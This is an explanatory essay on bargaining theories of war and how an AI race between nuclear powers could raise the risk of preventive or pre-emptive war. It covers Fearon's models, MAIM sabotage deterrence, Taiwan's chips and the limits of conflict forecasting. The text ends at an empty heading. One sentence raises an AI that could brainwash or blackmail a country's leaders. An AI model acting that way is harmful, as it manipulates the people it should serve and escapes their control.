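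The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that states can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks the second assumption usually holds, because states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a bargain exists even when the prize cannot be divided. For example, drawing lots would do less damage than a war, but the loser might not honour the result.

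Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer its harms. Owen Cotton-Barratt considers both in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. People under stress may misjudge technologies that change every few months. A dictator who expects AI to keep him in power without popular support also has less reason to avoid an unpopular war.

### Rivals who misjudge each other's strength

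Two states can fail to reach a bargain if both are too confident of winning. If each state in Fearon's example is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. Smaller errors can also prevent a bargain. If each puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent, each wants at least $40, which leaves $20 to bargain over. At 70 per cent, each wants at least $50, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

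Sensible governments could try to correct such errors by talking. Fearon argues that they often fail because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not change their minds by announcing that its army was good, because they would not have believed it. Explaining how it planned to win would have helped the Russians stop it.

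A government can rationally risk war when it does not know how much war would cost its rival. Suppose that A and B are in dispute over $100, that each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and that war would cost A $20. War would cost B between nothing and $40, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows the figure. B would always accept a demand for $50. If A demands $60, B will fight only if war would cost it less than $10, so there is a 25 per cent risk of war. This is still A's best choice, because it brings A $52.50 on average, more than any other demand would. Fearon shows that letting B speak first doesn't help in a game of this kind, because B would claim that war costs it little whatever the true figure.

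AI makes strength harder to judge. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania with differing views on how dangerous the race is. In her chapter, Kreps points out that AI has no visible equivalent of a missile count, because progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A state with a secret advantage would also face Japan's problem because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, it could not use the advantage on a small scale without giving its rivals a chance to learn and respond.

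Private information about military strength may matter less than this account suggests. If it mattered a great deal, a rival's firmness in a crisis should sometimes lead leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggests that ordinary limits on judgement may be a more important cause of disagreements about strength. In his 2025 chapter, he adds that secret hacking could make war slightly less likely, because a general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems will hesitate to start a complex operation.

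### A promise that nobody can enforce

Two states that know everything about each other can still go to war. Suppose state A is growing stronger and state B is not. Each year A demands some share of the disputed issue, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war decides the issue for good. A would win with probability p1 this year and with the higher probability p2 in every later year. Both states discount the future by a factor δ (delta), so if δ is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now.

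From the second year, A will demand as much as B will put up with, which is p2 + cB(1 − δ). The most A can do to keep the peace this year is to let B have everything. Fearon shows that B will attack this year anyway if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

The left side increases with A's future strength, and the right side increases with the cost of war to B. In the examples below, δ is 0.9, A starts with an even chance of winning (p1 = 0.5), and the cost of war to B equals the value of controlling the whole disputed issue for a year (cB = 1). These values make the right side 0.01. The columns for peace and war now give B's total payoffs, in the same unit as cB.

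| Shift in power | p2 | δp2 − p1 | Best peace for B | War now for B | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.55 | −0.005 | 4.15 | 4 | Peace |
| Large and sudden | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 4 | War |

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in six yearly steps of 0.05, no single step would meet Fearon's condition, and B would not attack. B would end up just as weak as in the sudden case, but it would keep enough of the disputed issue during those years to make peace worthwhile. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

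In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. A would gladly promise to stay moderate, but nobody could enforce the promise. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was strong enough to make Austria give way, it would have been tempted to press its advantage. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk war.

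Many people expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Cotton-Barratt explains that promises between states would then become unreliable. States mostly keep their word because they will deal with each other again and can punish a breach, but nobody could punish a state that had pulled far enough ahead. A government that expected a rival to pull ahead might see no better option than to start a war while it still could.

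*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, also treats the commitment problem as the greater danger, and says there is a significant risk of a "pre-emptive" war before superintelligence. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, uses the same word for an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. Such an attack is usually called preventive, while a pre-emptive attack is one made in the belief that the other side is about to strike.

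### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons weaken this motive for attack because they make war so destructive. In the sudden case above, war now is worth 5 to B before subtracting its losses, and the worst possible peace is worth 1, because B would have everything in the first year and nothing afterwards. B therefore has no reason to attack once its losses from war, cB, exceed 4, the value of four years' control of the whole disputed issue. (This figure comes from comparing the payoffs directly. Fearon's formula assumes that A's later demand is less than the whole issue, which stops being true here once cB exceeds 2.) In almost any dispute, B's losses from a nuclear exchange would be far greater than that. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival makes sense only to a government that expects to escape retaliation or believes its own survival is at stake.

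AI might seem to weaken an attacker's fear of retaliation and threaten the defender's survival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that it would find hidden missiles and submarines. Rendall and colleagues also report a worry that AI could run a missile defence that stops every missile.

Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that AI is very unlikely to make a well-protected nuclear deterrent useless. A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly on the first attempt, and no government could rehearse it. Even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A perfect missile shield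 would encourage rivals to smuggle bombs in instead.

North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one state conquer another with well-protected nuclear forces. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is weaker.

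Fearon's argument is more convincing about conquest than about stability. He grants that AI could weaken a country's current deterrent, and that trying to repair it could lead to a dangerous arms race. Countermeasures also take time to build, so they may not be ready if the threat appears suddenly. He offers no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he notes that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

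### Shooting first out of fear

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders may believe otherwise. He compares a pre-emptive war to a standoff between two gunslingers with no sheriff to stop them. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Fearon's 1995 model can include this temptation. Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if it strikes second. If pf − ps is greater than cA + cB, at least one side gains by attacking, whatever the peaceful division. In the $100 example, suppose the side that shoots first wins 60 per cent of the time. Each side then needs at least $40 to stay peaceful, instead of $30. At 70 per cent each needs $50, so any uneven split gives one of them a reason to shoot.

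Leaders act on what they believe, so an advantage does not have to be real to prompt an attack. Suppose B's admirals wrongly believe A's new AI system can find their submarines. In a crisis, they expect to lose their ability to retaliate if they wait, so they advise their government to prepare a launch. A knows that its system cannot find the submarines, but its denial would not prove this, because A would deny having the ability even if it had it. When A sees B preparing to launch, it has a reason to fire first. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

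History gives some reassurance. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same military technology until that July. Fearon notes that the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis, and that the political drawbacks of attacking first weighed against it until the end. He concludes that such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range. He also cites Thomas Schelling, who thought that each side's fear of surprise attack could increase the other's, and Powell, who argued that this does not happen between rational adversaries.

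The 1914 case is less reassuring for AI, because leaders might have to judge a capability that is only months old. In 2025 Fearon still thought a planned nuclear first strike was unlikely. He saw a greater danger that each side's fear would increase the other's in an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state could try to stop a rival's AI programme without an invasion. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, lists missile strikes on data centres, chip plants and power supplies, as well as hacking, sabotage and the assassination of researchers.

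*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on such attacks. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under the theory, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Because every state expects this response, no state tries to gain dominance this way.

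MAIM would offer a way around the commitment problem, because B would not have to trust A's promises if it could keep A from growing strong enough to break them. But B would have to notice A's bid in time, have the means to stop it and be willing to use them, and A would have to accept the damage without going to war.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that it would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued the same year that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. On that point they cite Wildeford and Delaney, and Zachary Burdette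 and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage relatively easy. A defender of MAIM could add that sabotage only needs to delay a programme, not destroy it. Fearon's model partly supports this. If sabotage spread a sudden jump from 0.5 to 0.8 over six yearly steps, B would no longer have a reason to go to war.

Mueller's analysis suggests that a government expecting sabotage can hide its AI facilities, reinforce them and build spares. These precautions are sensible, but each weakens the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on. Small covert attacks are easy to attempt and hard to trace, so they could become common without stopping a determined state's programme. An attack large enough to stop one would be easy to trace and could start a major war. The leading state may also be tempted to attack to stop others from catching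 up.

### Taiwan's chips

The United States and China could already go to war over the status of Taiwan, and the AI race has raised the stakes. According to Brundage, most advanced AI chips come from a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

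Fearon argued in 1995 that some of the things states bargain over are themselves sources of power, so a state that concedes them is weaker in every later negotiation. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. If chips decide who leads in AI, Taiwan resembles those islands, because by compromising over it Washington would also be conceding future military strength.

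The chips also give both sides a reason for restraint, since a war would probably stop production and hurt everyone who buys them. American export controls weaken that restraint. The fewer advanced chips China can buy, the less it would lose if the factories stopped, while the United States would lose as much as before. China would also lose less if it learned to make its own. This is an inference from incentives. Chinese leaders may not reason this way, and their claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry.

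Fearon writes that AI could improve China's targeting and so help it disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he thinks mobile, better-hidden launchers would reduce the problem. Overall, he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. His argument about nuclear deterrence is less reassuring here than elsewhere, because nuclear weapons protect a state's own survival far better than they protect an island that both sides want.

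### Would leaders risk a war over a forecast?

Superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders have no experience of anything like it. Rendall and colleagues think many of them will dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. Mueller adds that China may not want to stop American research. It could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

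Theft also makes preventive war less attractive. Brundage says that the leading AI companies are far from ready to keep out sophisticated state hackers, so other countries will not be far behind even if the United States stays ahead. Poor security is dangerous for other reasons, but it makes a large, sudden gap between the United States and a rival less likely.

Governments have taken enormous risks to prevent a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Doubt about superintelligence therefore makes an attack less likely only while it lasts, and it would fade just as the danger became real. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for deterrence than what it can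 do.

AI's effect on the risk of war is uncertain but still a reason for concern. Cotton-Barratt suggests that an outsider might think AI equally likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth or to raise it tenfold. On those odds, the average risk would be about five times today's level.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long time for mistakes. Faster development would shorten this period, provided rivals could follow each other's progress through published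 test results, computing use and energy consumption.

She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to anticipate how a rival might interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and rivals could run separate systems on shared protocols without revealing how those systems work. She concedes that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to a secretive one, and that authoritarian governments in particular may prefer secrecy.

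Brundage, whose chapter in the same collection is not a direct reply, thinks speed is itself a danger. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides spent years working out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and building contacts between diplomats and officers. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike, even on incomplete information.

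Their disagreement depends partly on timing. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the dangerous period is already short, and shortening it further would help little.

Kreps's argument is also incomplete, because openness reduces the danger from private information but does not solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's model of preventive war, each state knows exactly how strong the other is and will become, and the declining state attacks because it knows its rival will grow stronger. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. A fast, visible advance towards AGI could likewise convince a rival that it was about to lose its bargaining power permanently.

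The tools Kreps hopes for may also come too late. Cotton-Barratt sees similar promise in AI systems that help governments negotiate and inspect each other's weapons, but he expects the risk of war to rise before these systems are good enough to trust. The openness Kreps recommends would be useful at any speed of AI development, and governments could adopt it without hurrying.

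## Why the trigger of a war cannot be named in advance

A government can fear being overtaken for years without going to war. German generals had urged an attack on Russia for decades before 1914, and Europe came through crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war. The motive was present each time, so an observer could not have used it to predict which crisis would end in fighting. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that better research would not remove this difficulty. If wars result from reasoned decisions, he wrote, nobody can reliably tell in advance which crises will become wars.

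### Why a visible cause would not start a war

Gartzke starts from Fearon's bargaining model and first considers what both governments know. If both know that one has the larger navy or cares more about the disputed territory, they can agree on a settlement that favors that side. A known advantage therefore doesn't explain why they would fight instead.

Gartzke then points out that a government has to estimate some facts, such as how much loss its rival would bear, when it decides what to demand. He assumes that rational governments' estimates are right on average, because a government that kept making the same mistake would suffer for it and correct it. The errors that remain are specific to each case. State B fights if state A happens to underestimate what B would settle for, and takes the deal if A overestimates it.

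Gartzke compares such a government to an archer who allows for everything she has learned about her bow and the wind but still cannot land every arrow in the same spot. In statistics, the "error term" is the part of an outcome that a model's variables do not explain, and he places the outbreak of war there.

Uncertainty cannot always lead to war. If it did, a state that preferred a deal would see the war coming and reveal its secrets to avoid it. The conditions that precede a war must therefore also exist in disputes that end peacefully, and the governments involved cannot tell beforehand which disputes will lead to war.

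Gartzke illustrates this with a game of poker in which an official burns part of every player's money after each round. If the players could see one another's cards, they would settle up at once and go home. He also compares war to the stock market, where only unexpected news moves prices because they already reflect what traders know.

Researchers can still say a good deal about which states will not fight. They can rule out states that lack the means to reach each other, then states with no serious quarrel, then states that can communicate their resolve convincingly without fighting. The remaining states could go to war. Gartzke describes theories of this kind as "predictors not of war, but of peace", and thinks none can predict which of these states will fight.

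Gartzke is writing about which crises become wars, but his reasoning also applies to the incidents that start crises. If both governments in the invented case of the coastguard cutter had known that a collision that day would end in a naval battle, one would have kept its cutter in port or the other would have called its fishing boats home. If neither government wants a war, the incident that starts one will probably be something that officials had thought harmless or had not thought of.

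### Is it a coin toss?

Gartzke claimed that, among states that meet all the conditions for war, fighting should be about as likely as peace. In his proof, state A does not know how much a war would hurt state B, so it makes the largest demand that an average opponent would accept. Half of all opponents are tougher than average, and they reject the demand and fight.

Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, reported a mistake in the proof. The earlier example of two states disputing $100, where A did not know what war would cost B, shows that the even odds do not hold in general. The demand that suits the average opponent is $70, which half of all opponents would reject, and it would bring A $50 on average. A's best demand was $60, with a 25 per cent risk of war. The risk also changes with what war would cost A, which was $20 in that example:

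| Cost of war to A | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $70 | 50% |
| $10 | $65 | 37.5% |
| $20 | $60 | 25% |
| $30 | $55 | 12.5% |
| $40 | $50 | 0% |

A still cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces, so it cannot predict an individual war. But the rate of war depends on A's costs, which an outsider might be able to estimate. An insurer covering a thousand such disputes could then set a sensible premium without knowing which ones would end in fighting.

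This also means that a high accuracy score can be worthless. Where the risk of war is 25 per cent, a forecaster who always predicts peace will be right three times out of four and will miss every war. According to Coletta and Gartzke, correcting the proof makes the uncertainty explanation harder to test on large sets of historical cases than Gartzke had expected.

### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on an outside observer knowing no more than the governments do. An intelligence service with good sources in both capitals might know both sides' secrets and foresee a war that neither side expects. Gartzke accepts this in principle but doubts that researchers will ever be in that position. He warns that after a war they may conclude that a state was determined merely because it fought, which does not explain why it fought.

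It also assumes that leaders' mistakes cancel out. If leaders regularly overrate their own armies, an observer who knows this can predict better than they can. Expectations about AI might go wrong in the same way, since officials in rival capitals read many of the same predictions and could all overestimate the value of a lead.

The most serious gap is the commitment problem. In the earlier case of a large and sudden shift in power, state B attacks even though neither side has secrets, so anyone who knew the figures could predict the war.

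Gartzke explains why he sets aside wars caused by commitment problems. If the fighting eventually ends in a settlement, a solution to the commitment problem must exist, and well-informed states could have agreed to it beforehand. If no solution exists, the states must fight until one cannot go on, and the prospect of such a destructive war should deter them in all but extreme situations.

The first part of this reply is weak, because force can change things that a treaty cannot. A state whose chip factories have been destroyed will be weaker next year whether or not anyone keeps a promise. On the second part, Gartzke says he is simply asserting that wars of this kind are intense and relatively rare. That may be enough for a study of war in general, but a study of catastrophic risk cannot leave these wars out, because a war that kills millions of people is also intense and rare.

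The trigger matters less when a commitment problem is driving a state towards war. The declining state already wants to fight before some date and needs only a trigger. An observer who knew that date could forecast the war fairly well without knowing what would trigger it. Scholars still disagree about whether Germany was in this position in 1914.

### Would any spark have done in 1914?

On 28 June 1914, a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a grenade at the car carrying Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The grenade rolled off the folded roof and exploded under the car behind, wounding two officers. The archduke went on to a ceremony at the city hall and afterwards insisted on visiting one of the wounded men in hospital. On the way, the lead car took a wrong turn. A general told the archduke's driver to stop and back up, and the car stopped near Gavrilo Princip,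 another conspirator, who shot the archduke and his wife. The great powers were at war five weeks later.

The British historian F. H. Hinsley thought the details of the Sarajevo crisis hardly mattered, because if it had not started a great war, some other crisis would have done so before long. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, thought similarly about Vietnam. After the Vietcong attacked an American barracks at Pleiku in February 1965, he urged the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. He later admitted that he had thought of such attacks as streetcars, because he could count on another one coming along when he needed a pretext.

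Lebow (2000) disputed this view of triggers in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change*. In a later chapter, Lebow argues that the assassination of Franz Ferdinand changed politics in Vienna and Berlin in six ways, all of them probably necessary for war. Austrian leaders saw a challenge that they had to answer with force. The murder of a royal heir outraged both emperors. It also removed the leading opponent of war in Vienna, since Franz Ferdinand had expected an attack on Serbia to bring in Russia.

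The other three effects were in Germany. The assassination may have persuaded the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, to accept a risk of war he had previously refused. It helped him win over the Social Democrats, whose support he considered essential, because Germany could present itself as an innocent bystander. It also allowed him and the Kaiser to move towards war in small steps while telling themselves that others were to blame.

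Lebow borrows a counterfactual from the historian Samuel Williamson, in which Princip kills General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, who was travelling with Franz Ferdinand, instead of the archduke. Potiorek favoured war, so the war party would have lost a member, and Franz Ferdinand would have been alive to argue for restraint. An attack in the same city on the same day might then not have led to war.

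Timing also mattered in the outbreak of the First World War. Lebow traces the war to three largely separate developments: Germany's fear of fighting France and Russia at once, Austria-Hungary's troubles in the Balkans, and Russia's resolve not to back down again after its humiliation in 1909. He thinks they coincided for only about two years. By 1917, Russian rearmament and railways would have ruined Germany's plan to defeat France before turning east, and its generals might have adopted a defensive strategy. Russia might have had a revolution, and Franz Ferdinand, as emperor, might have been busy with a revolt in Hungary.

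In the same volume, Jack Levy accepts most of this analysis but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that German leaders also believed they would have no chance of victory by 1917, and argues that they would therefore have found another opportunity for war before then if the archduke had lived.

Lebow's best evidence is how often leaders turned down a war. Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia in December 1912, in the spring of 1913 and in October 1913, and decided against it each time. German leaders repeatedly rejected the army's requests to use a crisis as a pretext for war. This record makes it hard to believe that just any incident would have started the war. Levy can reply that Germany could still wait in those years, so its restraint in 1912 is a poor guide to what it would have done in 1915. He also concedes that nobody can confidently confirm claims about what would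 otherwise have happened.

The political scientist William Thompson took a third position in 2003, stressing that several rivalries reached a crisis at the same time. Levy counts him among those who give priority to the underlying causes. When alliances link rivalries, a quarrel between two states can draw in the others, so the danger depends on how many rivalries are tense at once.

Gartzke's explanation also applies to part of what happened in 1914. According to Levy, there would have been no war if German leaders had not expected Britain to stay neutral at first. They were wrong, but even the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was unsure what Britain would do. Nobody yet had the information that might have prevented the war, so no spy could have stolen it.

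These views call for different kinds of forecast. If Hinsley was right, a forecaster should watch the shifting balance of power and ignore incidents, and governments that prevent one incident will only postpone the war. If Lebow was right, postponing a war may prevent it altogether, because the conditions for it may pass. His account also suggests watching especially for incidents that silence advocates of restraint or let a government present itself as the victim. On Thompson's view, a forecaster should worry most when several disputes are tense at the same time.

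The evidence from 1914 does not settle which view is right, but under any of them, no one could have named the trigger in advance. Even the conspirators did not expect a war, according to Lebow, and their organisers in Belgrade had tried to call off the assassination.

### How well forecasters do

Researchers are much better at forecasting where fighting is likely than when a new war will start. In 2011, a team led by Håvard Hegre made long-range forecasts of civil war. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that the forecasts for the first nine years, 2010 to 2018, were reasonably accurate. They did better on major conflicts than on minor ones and missed some important regional shifts.

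ViEWS, a project that produces early warnings of violence, set a harder test. It asked teams of political scientists, economists and statisticians to predict changes in the number of people killed. They had to submit their forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 by September 2020, which, as PRIO notes, kept anyone from fitting a model to events that had already happened. The teams also made predictions for 2017 to 2019 as a further check. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that models could beat a simple baseline, but that there is probably a limit to how accurate they can be.

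Conflict forecasting models work largely because fighting tends to recur in the same places and spread to neighbouring ones. The places where people are being killed this month are a good guide to where people will be killed next month. Such a forecast can help an aid agency decide where to send food, but it is of little use for judging the risk of war between the United States and China, whose forces last fought each other in the Korean War.

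New wars are harder to forecast partly because they are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, each for one peaceful country over one month, and war breaks out in five of these cases. The model warns of four of the five wars and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 995 cases. That is about 50 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of its warnings are right. A model that never warned of war would be right in 99.5 per cent of cases but would miss all five wars.

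According to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) concluded in *Predicting armed conflict* that prediction is possible only within a very limited scope. They attributed this to the complexity of world history and a shortage of good data. Later events gave their caution some support. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024) note in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* that 2022 was the deadliest year of armed conflict since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and that recent conflicts have drawn attention to forecasters' failures.

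Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asks whether these failures come from poor models and data or from something inherently unpredictable in conflict. If poor models and data are the cause, forecasts should gradually improve. Gartzke's argument implies that they will improve only up to a point, because forecasters can get better at identifying which states could fight but not at predicting which of them will. The ViEWS contest is consistent with this, but six months of forecasts are too few to show where the limit is.

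### Estimating the risk without knowing the trigger

A life insurer does not know which of its customers will die next year, but it knows roughly how many will. The risk of war between two states can be treated in a similar way. Suppose that their ships, aircraft and hackers get into 20 serious incidents a year, and that each incident has a 0.05 per cent chance of leading to war, or one in 2,000. Both figures are invented. If n is the number of incidents a year, q is the chance that one of them leads to war, and T is the number of years, then the chance of at least one war is very close to

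1 − exp(−nqT)

Over ten years, nqT is 20 × 0.0005 × 10, or 0.1, so the chance of war is 1 − exp(−0.1), about 9.5 per cent. The calculation uses no information about what the incidents are, so a forecaster could get this probability right without knowing which of the 200 incidents, if any, would start a war.

An AI race could increase either number. Two navies that distrust each other may send more patrols into the same waters, which raises n, and a government that sees each collision as a test of its resolve raises q. With invented figures again, the results over ten years are:

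| Incidents a year | Chance that one leads to war | Chance of war within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 0.05% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 33% |

No single incident looks very dangerous in any of these cases. Even in the last row, 999 out of 1,000 incidents end without a war. An official who has handled 50 of them successfully might reasonably feel that the system works, although the two states have a one-in-three chance of going to war within the decade.

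The formula assumes that incidents are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the next. Real incidents are often connected. Suppose the original figures hold for nine calm years out of the ten, but the other is a crisis year with 40 incidents, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to war. The ten-year risk rises to about 25 per cent, and most of it falls in the crisis year. A forecaster who had measured the rates only in calm years would have estimated less than half that risk.

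A connection between incidents does not always raise the total risk of war. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that relations are so good that no incident could lead to war, or so bad that each incident has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so. The average chance per incident is still 0.05 per cent, but the ten-year risk is about 9 per cent, slightly less than before. Governments may also learn from a frightening incident and handle the next one better.

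Levy's account of 1914 is a more serious problem for the formula. A government looking for a pretext has some control over incidents, so their number matters much less. In the formula, halving the number of incidents almost halves the risk, but if Levy is right about Germany, halving the number of crises might only have delayed the war by a year or two. The calculation therefore suits two governments that would both rather avoid a war, and it is least reliable when one of them thinks its time is running out.

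The main difficulty in using the formula is estimating its inputs. Governments could count their incidents, at least roughly, but the chance that one leads to war is much harder to estimate because none has done so. If 200 incidents pass without a war, a standard statistical rule supports only the conclusion that the chance per incident is probably below 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent, which is 30 times the figure in the example. A peaceful decade is also weak evidence about whether the risk has doubled. The chance of such a decade is about 90 per cent if each incident carries a 0.05 per cent risk of war, and about 82 per cent if each carries a 0.1 per cent risk.

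There has been no earlier AI race between nuclear powers, so analysts have no record of incidents from which to estimate how often one leads to war. The Cold War is an imperfect guide because the Soviet Union and the United States were not competing over a technology whose military value might change within months. To show that the chance of war per incident was probably below 0.05 per cent, an analyst would need to observe about 6,000 incidents without a war. At 20 incidents a year, that would take 300 years, and the chance per incident would have to stay the same throughout.

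## How a small incident grows into a war, and why most do not

A collision at sea can end in compensation or in a naval battle, depending on what the two governments do in the hours and weeks that follow. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a battle, but historians and political scientists know a good deal about the steps that lead to one and what interrupts them.

### How a dispute grows

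The simplest step is retaliation. In the invented case of the coastguard cutter, four fishermen drown. If the two sides then take turns retaliating, and each reply kills 50% more people than the last blow, the tenth reply kills about 230 people. The exchange ends after two or three replies if each one instead kills half as many people as the last. A government tends to feel its own losses more keenly than its rival's, so both may believe they are only matching the last blow even as the death toll from each one rises.

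Alliances bring other states into a conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives the example of Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels could trigger the defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States. If the United States did nothing, its other allies would question whether it would defend them. Alliances also prevent fighting, because an attacker would face a stronger opponent. Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, and found that the commitment stopped the adversary from escalating in most of them but failed in 41.4 per cent.

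Leaders may also fear looking weak. Once a president promises on television to punish the other side, a dispute over a boat and four deaths also puts the president's credibility at stake. Some leaders make such promises on purpose, because a threat is more convincing if dropping it would be humiliating. If both leaders do this, neither can easily back down.

Military plans can be hard to stop once they are under way. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser received a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. A modern government can recall a submarine more easily than Moltke could redirect his troop trains, but a rival that sees submarines leaving port cannot tell whether they are going to hide or to attack.

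Governments sometimes increase the danger deliberately. Schelling (1980) explains why in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A nuclear power that threatens all-out war over a small island is also threatening to destroy itself, so its rival may not believe it, but may take more notice of a threat that "leaves something to chance". Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat can be believable even if the driver would rather surrender than die, because the speed creates a risk of a crash that neither man fully controls.

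States can do something similar by putting forces on alert or by fighting a limited war. Either makes a general war more likely, through panic, a false alarm or a misread move, and the rival can reduce the risk by giving way. Schelling describes the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism that might set off general war. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure the fighting will stay limited, because merely announcing a higher risk would not work.

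Each step can look like a reasonable gamble. Schelling notes that if a step carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, the odds of avoiding it are nineteen to one. But six such steps carry a combined risk of about 26 per cent.

The same uncertainty holds governments back. Schelling suggests that the Chinese or the Russians may have been cautious over Quemoy, an island near the Chinese coast held by Taiwan's government, because nobody fully understood how small wars become big ones. Even if they trusted the Americans to try to keep a war limited, they could have thought the risk too high. Many incidents probably stay small for this reason.

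### What faster decisions would change

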